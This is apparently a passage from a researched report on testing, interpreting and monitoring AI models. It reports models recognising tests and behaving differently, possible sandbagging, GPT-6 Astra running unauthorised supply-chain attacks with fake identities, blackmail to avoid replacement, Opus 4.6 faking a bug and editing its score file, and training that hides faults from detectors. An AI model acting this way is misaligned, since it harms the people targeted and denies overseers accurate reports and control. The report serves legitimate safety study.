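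Two problems would remain even in a perfect simulation. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. And old conversations cannot include things people had no reason to try until the new model made them possible. If a new model is the first that can break into secure networks, its predecessor's chat logs will contain few useful examples of people asking for this.

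### Models that recognise tests

A test query can match a real one in subject and wording but still contain clues that it is a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are a poor guide to real use, however large the sample.

Tests can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can detect them. Suppose a model always behaves well when it detects a test, and it detects 99% of tests. If it passes 10,000 tests, only about 100 of them provide evidence about how it behaves when it does not detect a test. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate in those situations is therefore about 3%, a hundred times what testers would calculate by counting all 10,000.

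A model can realistically recognise 99% of tests if someone asks it directly. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. Across six kinds of standard test, it classified 98.9 to 100% of the records as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

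A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chains of thought for remarks that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Such remarks appeared in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. The model reasoned about how someone would grade or oversee its work in 62 to 76% of the alignment tests, compared with 0.12% in real use. Models can also recognise a test without saying so, so the figures for remarks probably understate how often GPT-5.2 recognised one.

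The deployment simulation largely avoids this problem because it consists of real conversations. All three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

The problem has become serious enough in newer models to affect what testers will conclude. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo found little misbehaviour but higher rates of evaluation awareness, and therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment in either direction. Six days after release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

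Evaluation awareness can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. A model that believes nothing around it is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test, and their guesses about its scoring led them to do more damage. So testers who find that a model recognised the test don't know which way to correct the result.

### Abilities that tests fail to bring out

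A model can also fail a test of an ability it has, for example if the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or unhelpful instructions. It might even *sandbag*, or do badly on purpose. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to do this covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it". The admission is about the limits of the tests and isn't evidence that Astra has sandbagged.

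A recent AISI test shows how much time can matter. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had done so in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

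Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time for a successful run as 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have missed at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes and might have concluded that the model was unreliable at this kind of attack. AISI treats its results as the least the models can do, and says that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

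In other respects the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is good evidence that these models can devise and carry out a long attack, but weaker evidence that they could do so against a well-defended company.

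Testers can search harder for a hidden ability or behaviour by optimising the prompts or training the model to show it. Jones and colleagues point out that this can mislead testers, either by finding a behaviour so rare that no user would encounter it or by missing a common one through searching in the wrong place.

### Tests that gave warning

Tests are much better at finding behaviour that is common in some identifiable situation. If a model does something in 29% of runs in that situation, the chance of not seeing it in ten runs is only about 3%, so testers mainly need to think of the right situation.

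AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, drawing partly on earlier incidents. It gave the model a security task in a simulated environment, with the classifiers that normally block hacking turned off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack puts malicious code into software that other people install. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

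Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra first sent harmless contributions to gain the reviewer's approval. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

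Unclear instructions may explain some of this, as they did in the shutdown experiments. AISI therefore rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. AISI names evaluation awareness as the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have noticed that the environment was simulated. It concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

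The two models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own simulation of ordinary agent work. The simulation recorded 34 serious warnings for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. Astra therefore did about half as badly as Sol in the simulation, but more than four times as badly in the other test. These results are compatible because the tests put the models in different situations. A developer who had only the simulation result could reasonably have called Astra the safer model, and for most office work it may be. However, Astra also searched for passwords and similar credentials more often than its predecessor in the simulation, which hinted at the other result.

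AISI's method depends on someone having seen a similar failure before. For example, nobody had a reason to test for a secret message board until agents had built one. AISI considers finding new kinds of failure in advance an urgent and unsolved problem.

Tests can also change what a developer does. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Tests before release are supposed to keep a model with such a problem from being released, but they failed to do so with GPT-4o's flattery.

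After a short delay, OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about two weeks before AISI published its Zero Energy results, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI says that it released the model with tighter safeguards on risky security work than the version AISI tested. Those safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the model's abilities, which is a separate problem from the model exceeding its authorised scope. Zero Energy did not measure whether the new version stays within that scope more reliably than the one OpenAI shelved.

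## What examining the internals adds

Tests only show what a model does in situations that someone thought to set up. But a network computes a great deal that never appears in its answers, and some of it may reveal a tendency before anything triggers the behaviour. For example, someone who could read the cat and dog classifier's internal activity as it sorted an ordinary picture of a cat might notice that it responds to sofas, without needing a picture of a dog on a sofa. Researchers have built several kinds of tool for reading this activity, but so far the tools have been better at explaining known behaviour than at finding unknown behaviour.

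### Splitting activity into features

An *activation* is the number that a neuron outputs for a given input. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, simpler network that tries to undo superposition, the overlap of several features in the same neurons. Researchers record the activations x at one layer of a model while it processes a lot of text. The autoencoder turns each x into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list. Gradient descent adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

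(distance between x and the rebuilt x)² + λ · (sum of the feature strengths),

where λ sets how strongly training favours short lists.

The earlier example of two neurons and three features shows why the second term is needed. A picture with whiskers and a sofa gives the outputs 0.5 and 0.87. Whiskers and sofa at strength 1 each reproduce these outputs. Whiskers at 1.5, sofa at 1.5 and grass at 0.5 also reproduce them, because equal amounts of the three features cancel out. The strengths add up to 2 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, so training favours the first, which is correct. The autoencoder would still find nothing in a picture with all three features, because their effects on the outputs cancel.

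Researchers name each feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. The names are informal, and the preference for short lists of features is an assumption about how networks work. A feature also shows only what a model is representing, not what it will do. A blackmail feature might be strong because the model is considering blackmail or because it is summarising a crime novel.

### One answer, step by step

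Researchers at Anthropic developed *attribution graphs* to see how features lead to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

1. Train a replacement for the model's layers of neurons. Theirs has 30 million features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the layers compute.
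2. Run the prompt. Wherever the replacement's result differs from the original's, add an "error node" to make up the difference. Copy the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another, without trying to explain them.
3. Calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers each later feature and the final answer.
4. Remove the parts that contribute little, and group features with related meanings by hand.

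In the finished graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which promote naming a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because there would be no reason to expect a model that had only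 memorised a link between Dallas and Austin to name California's capital.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs leave the error nodes unexplained and do not show why the model attends to one word and not another. A mechanism that matters for safety could be in either of these gaps.

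An attribution graph covers one prompt, but it can suggest what will happen on others. In one case the model had to work out a calculation that involved the cosine of 23,423, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. According to the graph, the model worked backwards from the user's answer. It was about to multiply by 5, so it wrote 0.8 for the previous step to reach 4. Lindsey and colleagues therefore predicted that the written reasoning would follow whatever answer the user suggested, and it did when they varied the suggestion. Gao and colleagues also correctly predicted behaviour on new inputs from a mechanism, in their case with nested lists. But Lindsey and colleagues had analysed the prompt with a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault doesn't have.

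### Words that a model is ready to say

A more recent tool is much cheaper and covers any prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. It lists the words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, now or later. The idea is to measure how a small change in the activity at a middle layer would change the activity at the last layer, which determines the next word. These derivatives form a matrix J for each layer:

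J = average of ∂(activity at the last layer) / ∂(activity at this layer).

The average covers 1,000 prompts and many positions in each. A pattern that leads to a word in only one context mostly disappears from the average, while one that generally prepares the model to output the word remains. Researchers read the activity h at a point in a new text by computing J·h, passing it through the model's final step, and listing the highest-scoring words.

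In one demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about 3² − 2 while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list of words read from the model's internals contained "arithmetic" at early layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of this appeared in the model's output. The listed words also correspond to patterns the model uses. When the model had silently chosen soccer as its sport, replacing the "soccer" pattern with the "rugby" pattern made it report rugby.

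The lens produced the clearest example so far of an internal method revealing behaviour that tests had not shown. Gurnee and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 180 times on a version of the test in which a model can blackmail an executive to avoid replacement, and it never attempted blackmail. By the rule for clean tests given earlier, this puts the rate below about 1.7% with 95% confidence. But the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and "leverage" and "survival" later. The researchers removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and related words and reran the scenario. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%.

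So the clean result depended partly on the model recognising the test, which made the 1.7% bound misleading for situations it would take to be real. But in the other 167 runs, the altered model did not attempt blackmail and usually gave ethical reasons. Removing these patterns may also have impaired the model in other ways, so the 7% rate does not estimate how often the unaltered model would attempt blackmail in a real office. Researchers had also studied this scenario since 2025, so they already knew what to look for.

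By design, the lens can list only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it does not show how the listed concepts are related. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The patterns it reads typically account for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues found that well-practised tasks can proceed without involving these patterns, and they warn that a misaligned behaviour might also proceed without them if training has reinforced it enough.

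### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers test whether an examiner can discover an unknown fault by planting one and asking other people to look for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents in which reward models favour, for example, recipes that include chocolate. They then rewarded it for acting on some of these supposed flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also exploited flaws from the documents that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

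Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. The result, often cited as a success for interpretability, doesn't show whether the weights would have been enough without the training data, which included the documents that gave the objective away.

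Later work on the same model shows what internal evidence can add once someone has a suspicion. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the supposed flaws of reward models that was active in all 100 short chats they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they presented the same questions without the chat format. The model also tended to add a rhyme about the task after a poem, and suppressing this and related features cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. But in the graph for a recipe answer, most of the push towards chocolate came from connections that did not involve these features, so training seems to have produced both a general objective and a separate habit. It would have been hard to tell these apart using only the model's answers.

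Gurnee and colleagues found that the words "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the lens's top 25 on this model, even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?" The words never appeared there for a similar model without the objective. An examiner would want this kind of warning, because the answer to a multiplication problem doesn't suggest a hidden objective. But the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice the two words among many ordinary ones, like "assistant" and "chat", and guess what they meant.

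They also examined the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tests. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens listed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began its reply. It listed almost none of them for a version without that training. The signal was already substantial in a version that had been trained on documents about cheating but not yet rewarded for it, so it may partly reflect the content of those documents. There was no signal on questions unrelated to programming, where the model behaved well. An examiner would therefore have had to use programming requests to detect this fault, just as a tester would.

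### Comparing the tools with ordinary questions

Human audits are expensive and cannot be repeated with people who already know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

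With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used only the model's outputs, though they needed more control over its input than ordinary users have. One had the model continue plain text outside the chat format, with a second model supplying varied openings, and raised success to 58.0%. A similar tool that had the model write the user's next message reached 53.2%, and one that forced its reply to begin with chosen words reached 51.6%. Tools that read or altered activations did worse. One that pushed activations toward honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because the model confessed to faults it did not have and the auditor pursued them.

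One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with it rarely revealed this, and none of the internal tools helped. When the model had to write messages as if it were the user, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed up on this and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

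Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One model's answers were sceptical of AI regulation when they discussed particular laws. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it also had access to the autoencoder's features, some of which related to AI governance. But two of the output-only tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

A tool can also find evidence that the auditor doesn't use. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor, Haiku 4.5, kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might have understood the hint, so the low scores partly reflect Haiku 4.5's weakness.

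Other comparisons give similar results. *Pando* (2026) describes 720 models trained to make decisions using small decision trees. When a model explained its decisions honestly, asking it was at least as useful for predicting its behaviour as any internal method. Internal methods are most needed when a model's explanations are missing or false, but *Pando* also analyses why most of these methods fail despite full access to the model. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not clearly helped auditing agents either.

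More favourable evidence comes from *natural language autoencoders*, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents auditing a deliberately misaligned model did better with these autoencoders than with other tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data. According to the website Noqta, the agents identified the model's hidden motivation in 12 to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% for the other tools. This is a clear improvement, but an agent that misses the motivation in at least 85% of runs cannot certify a model as safe.

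The descriptions can also be false. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, which it can do even if some of its claims are wrong. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found ways to reduce the number of false claims. They also found that performance on all their tests improved early in training, but that longer training could make it worse on some auditing tasks. The training score is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful the descriptions are.

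All these audits involve planted faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on models with implanted behaviours may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief training on one behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of a model. A natural fault could therefore be harder to find.

### Internal evidence before a release

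Anthropic has used both the lens and natural language autoencoders on models it was preparing to release. The most detailed published cases come from its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026.

In one test session, Opus 4.6 was supposed to find a bug in an operating system's code. It failed, planted a bug of its own and presented it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another session, the model edited the file that contained its performance score, and the lens listed "manipulation" as it typed the false numbers. In a third, a subagent approved an action on the model's behalf, and the model treated this as a human's approval. The lens listed "fake" and "fraud".

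A careful reader of these transcripts would have found the misconduct without looking inside the model. The internal evidence mainly helps to distinguish deception from error, which affects what developers should do next even when the verdict on the session is the same. A model that mistakes a subagent's approval for human approval needs clearer information, but clearer information is unlikely to help if the model represents the approval as fraudulent.

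Internal evidence could also change how much weight good results deserve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that during the audit their method found cases in which Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Noqta puts the rates at about 16% for tasks involving destructive code and 26% for prompts from a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share. A search of the model's written reasoning would have missed these cases. The rates do not show how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real. Finding that out takes an experiment such as the one on blackmail.

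Developers would find it hard to turn such a signal into an automatic alarm. Gurnee and colleagues compared the autoencoders with the lens at about 94,000 points in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6. The autoencoders flagged 198 of these points as showing unspoken evaluation awareness. A simple score based on the lens ranked a flagged point above an unflagged one about 85% of the time, which is good agreement for two such different methods. But an alarm set to go off at 10% of the unflagged points would go off at roughly 9,400 of them, and at no more than 198 flagged ones.

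The methods sometimes give conflicting results, and it is hard to know which is right. Opus 4.6 once answered in Russian when a user wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at night. According to the autoencoders, the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The lens listed no specifically Russian words at those points. The researchers scored the lens lower for this in their comparison because they had taken the correct answers from the autoencoder study. The lens may have missed a real representation, or the autoencoders may have indicated one that did not exist.

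### Training that hides the evidence

If developers train a model against a detector, the model may learn to avoid detection rather than behave well. Sheshadri and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about this. They planted behaviours in models with either documents that described the behaviours or example conversations. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate safe answers or by a method that also penalised confessions. The table shows the average change in the auditor's success rate with tools that use activations, compared with chat alone.

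| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training not to confess | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 |
| Example conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 |

The training targeted the models' outputs, and no internal tool contributed to the score. Even so, the internal tools went from helping to hurting on the models trained on documents. Methods that use only outputs also did worse. On the hardest models, in the last row, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Developers routinely train commercial models' statements about themselves, so this problem could arise even if nobody trains against an interpretability tool.

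After ordinary safety training, the model that cheated on programming tests behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some programming work. The lens signal on programming requests weakened but did not disappear, so in this case the lens could still detect the fault.

Gurnee and colleagues also deliberately changed a model's internal activity, by training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short reflections on the ethical principles involved when it was interrupted in the middle of tasks. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the bug as real. After the training, the lens listed more words such as "honestly" and "truth", and when the researchers removed the patterns for these and similar words, the score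 rose to 0.22. The new words therefore reflected a change that affected behaviour. There would be less reason to expect such a link if developers directly rewarded a model for having these words in its lens output.

Goodfire suggests keeping some tools only for checking. That may not protect against the effect in the table, where even tools not used in training became less useful.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

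*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member's personal account, describes a more ambitious approach that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on. ARC aims to calculate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from a model's weights and a description of its likely inputs, without needing to see an example of the behaviour.

Suppose a classifier works properly unless four particular pixels all have the maximum brightness, in which case it always answers "cat". If each pixel's brightness is chosen independently and uniformly from 256 levels, the chance of this is (1/256)⁴, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A million random test pictures would almost certainly not include such a case, but someone who found the rule in the weights could calculate its probability exactly. Such rules are hard to find in a real network because they are not written out explicitly in its weights.

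Roughly, ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it doesn't rely on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Its example is estimating the average of λ(i) over all the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion), where λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For instance, λ(10) = +1 because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3.

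Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with λ = +1 and 480 with λ = −1, so the values add up to 40. Sampling assumes that the other numbers are like those we checked, and estimates the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the value for one number carries no information about the value for another. The estimate for each unchecked number therefore stays at 0, and the estimated average over all 2³⁰ numbers is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better.

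The estimate depends on the quality of the argument behind it. Mathematicians have proved that even and odd are about equally common, but not that the values are unrelated. ARC believes that if they were related, there would be a reason for the pattern, which someone could give the estimator as "advice". Similarly, if a network has a surprising tendency, something in its structure must be responsible, and an estimator that accounts for that structure should give the right answer.

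ARC's main success so far is with networks whose weights are random. The calculation starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out the distribution of activity at each layer in turn. This is easy for a single neuron. Suppose it has two independent inputs, each following a standard bell curve, and it multiplies them by 3 and 4 and adds the results. The sum follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the neuron outputs the sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise, we can calculate without trying any inputs that its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0.

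Later layers are harder because their neurons share inputs and are no longer independent. ARC's method therefore also tracks cumulants, statistics that describe the shape of the distributions and how the neurons vary together. For plain layered networks, it needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, on average over random choices of the weights.

Trained networks are different because training gives their weights structure that the estimator would need to take into account. Wu and Hilton ran the closest test on trained models. They estimated how often small language models, with up to four layers, would choose a particular unlikely word on inputs from a precisely defined source. They ran the models billions of times to establish the true rates, which were between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

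The paper compared two kinds of method for estimating how often a model produces a rare word, each limited to about 65,000 runs. The first was importance sampling, applied to the choice of inputs. The second recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fitted a probability distribution to it, and calculated how often that distribution would lead to the rare word. Both did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did best, even though the second method is closer to ARC's goal. Importance sampling depends on finding examples, however, so it would not work for a fault that nobody can trigger, such as one that requires a secret password.

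### What is still missing

ARC's researchers say they do not know how to describe the structure of a trained network in general, or exactly how an estimator should use such a description. They have no non-trivial example of this kind that they fully understand. Finding simple examples that work would be a big step forward, and they write that continued failure to find any "will be a huge red flag".

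Real inputs are another problem, because the result for random networks assumes that inputs follow a known mathematical distribution, and nobody has a formula for what people ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn this distribution from samples because nothing has shaped users' questions to deceive developers, whereas training may have shaped a model to look good to them. Its researchers have spent very little time on this part. They also haven't settled what a model should be aligned to, and they can't estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without defining it.

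ARC eventually wants to train models to reduce the estimated probability of catastrophe, which is a form of training against a detector. The estimator would have to stay accurate while training pushed the model towards any error in it. The finished weights may not contain enough accessible information for this. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code in a reasonable time than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, examining them would add nothing useful to testing its behaviour. Ordinary training probably hides much less, since researchers can find features and circuits in trained networks, but ARC can't assume this for an estimator that models are trained against. It therefore plans to watch the whole training process and record each piece of structure as it forms.

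ARC has also proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which would flag an answer that looks good but came about in an unusual way. For example, the classifier might correctly label a cat on a sofa because of the sofa. No test of accuracy would catch this, because the answer is right, but a detector that compared it with how the classifier normally recognises cats could. If the method worked, it would help with both deception and cheating in training. According to ARC, nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold while ARC's researchers try to understand why models perform well.

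## What monitoring after release can catch

Once a policy is in use, people put it in situations that no tester thought of. Its developer can monitor the conversation, the commands an agent issues, the model's internal activity or its chain of thought. This monitoring covers the policy's behaviour in a particular run but does not measure its influence, which can grow even when every run looks faultless.

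### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one run in 100,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10 million runs, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags about 100,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless runs, which makes about 1,050 false alarms for each true one. In general,

false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − p) / (sp),

where p is the share of runs that are harmful, s is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless runs that it flags.

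If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing the 100,000 false ones takes more than 8,000 hours, or four to five years of one person's work. Even a monitor that caught every harmful run would raise 1,000 false alarms for each true one. To reduce that to one false alarm for each true one, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 105,000 harmless runs. Confirming that rate would take over 300,000 harmless runs without a false alarm, by the rule for clean tests given earlier.

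Developers therefore often use two monitors in sequence, where a second, more expensive monitor checks whatever the first flags. If the second has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, about 1,000 false alarms and 90 true ones remain. In practice, both monitors will often flag the same harmless runs, so the second removes fewer false alarms than this.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens after each one. If the system just generates another answer, thousands may be acceptable, but a security team woken every night by false alarms will start to ignore all alarms.

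OpenAI uses a monitor that grades misconduct from 0 to 4, where level 4 means that an action seems to belong to a broader misaligned plan. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, level 4 had appeared only in false alarms and artificial tests of the monitor. Levels 1 and 2 are much more common. In the simulation of 54,218 office tasks described earlier, the monitor assigned them to 13.62% of Astra's runs, or about 7,400. Many of these may be real but minor faults, such as overstating success, and no company could have people read every such case among millions of users.

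### Conversations and actions

The simplest monitors check a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked questions and answers separately. The new one checks each answer together with its question while the model is still writing, so it can stop a harmful answer partway.

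In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the earlier version. It also needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier run on every exchange. Its false alarm rate was therefore at most about 0.05%. At that rate, the other numbers from the example above would still give about 53 false alarms for each true one. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the system and found no single method that got detailed answers to all eight of their target questions. This is good evidence for a monitor that looks for a known kind of misuse, but the same monitor would not detect a chatbot flattering its users.

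A monitor can also read an agent's commands and their results. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that many highly destructive behaviours are obvious from the agent's actions alone. Subtler faults are not obvious from actions alone, because a model that deliberately does poor research may leave the same record as one that makes an honest mistake.

OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the chain of thought as well as the actions. It runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation when it detects something severe. The company applies it to nearly all outside use of Astra with tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". But the monitor cannot pause requests or link them into one run with some types of connection. OpenAI also warns that an agent may do harm before the monitor intervenes.

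### Classifiers that read internal activity

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies the activations x at each of the n tokens in a text by a fixed list of weights w and averages the results:

score = (1/n) · Σ w·x.

The probe raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. It needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

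Probes can fail on inputs unlike their training examples, such as much longer texts. Suppose a probe averages its scores over all tokens, and ten suspicious tokens score 5 each while the rest score 0. The average is 0.5 in a text of 100 tokens but only 0.005 in a text of 10,000. The circuit that closed nested brackets failed on long lists for the same reason. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long inputs with probes that use the highest-scoring token or short passage instead of an average. They also combined a probe with a language model, which they consulted only when the probe's score was neither clearly high nor clearly low, about 8% of the time. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the margins of error were wide.

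Google now uses probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues studied only users' requests and did not fully solve the problems of long conversations and deliberate attempts to get around safety training. OpenAI uses similar classifiers to detect when a model may be about to produce harmful content, then holds back the rest of the answer while a second check determines whether to block it.

Setting the threshold for a probe that monitors agents is hard because developers may have few independent examples of harmless work. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes one setting in which researchers used 100 harmless cases to choose a threshold that should have kept false alarms below 10%, but the rate on new cases was 18.7%. A stricter threshold, meant to keep the rate below 5%, produced no false alarms in the same test. In another setting, the researchers had only 23 harmless cases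 and could not set a threshold with enough confidence. They did not measure the burden of human review or of blocking harmless actions, so the results do not show whether the monitors would be worth using.

A probe also needs labelled examples of what it should detect. Someone would have to suspect that the cat and dog classifier relies on sofas before they could train a probe to detect this.

### The case for reading the chain of thought

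A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning depends less on labelled examples, because the model's goal may be written there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for such monitors and gives two reasons to expect useful evidence in the chain of thought.

A language model has to write out some of its reasoning when a task is sufficiently hard. It passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, so if a task takes more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model must write down intermediate results and read them back. People can usually understand this reasoning because models learn from human writing.

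The second is propensity, meaning that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Models that cheat or sabotage a task have often said so in their chains of thought. This evidence is less secure, because a model could leave those thoughts out and still complete the task.

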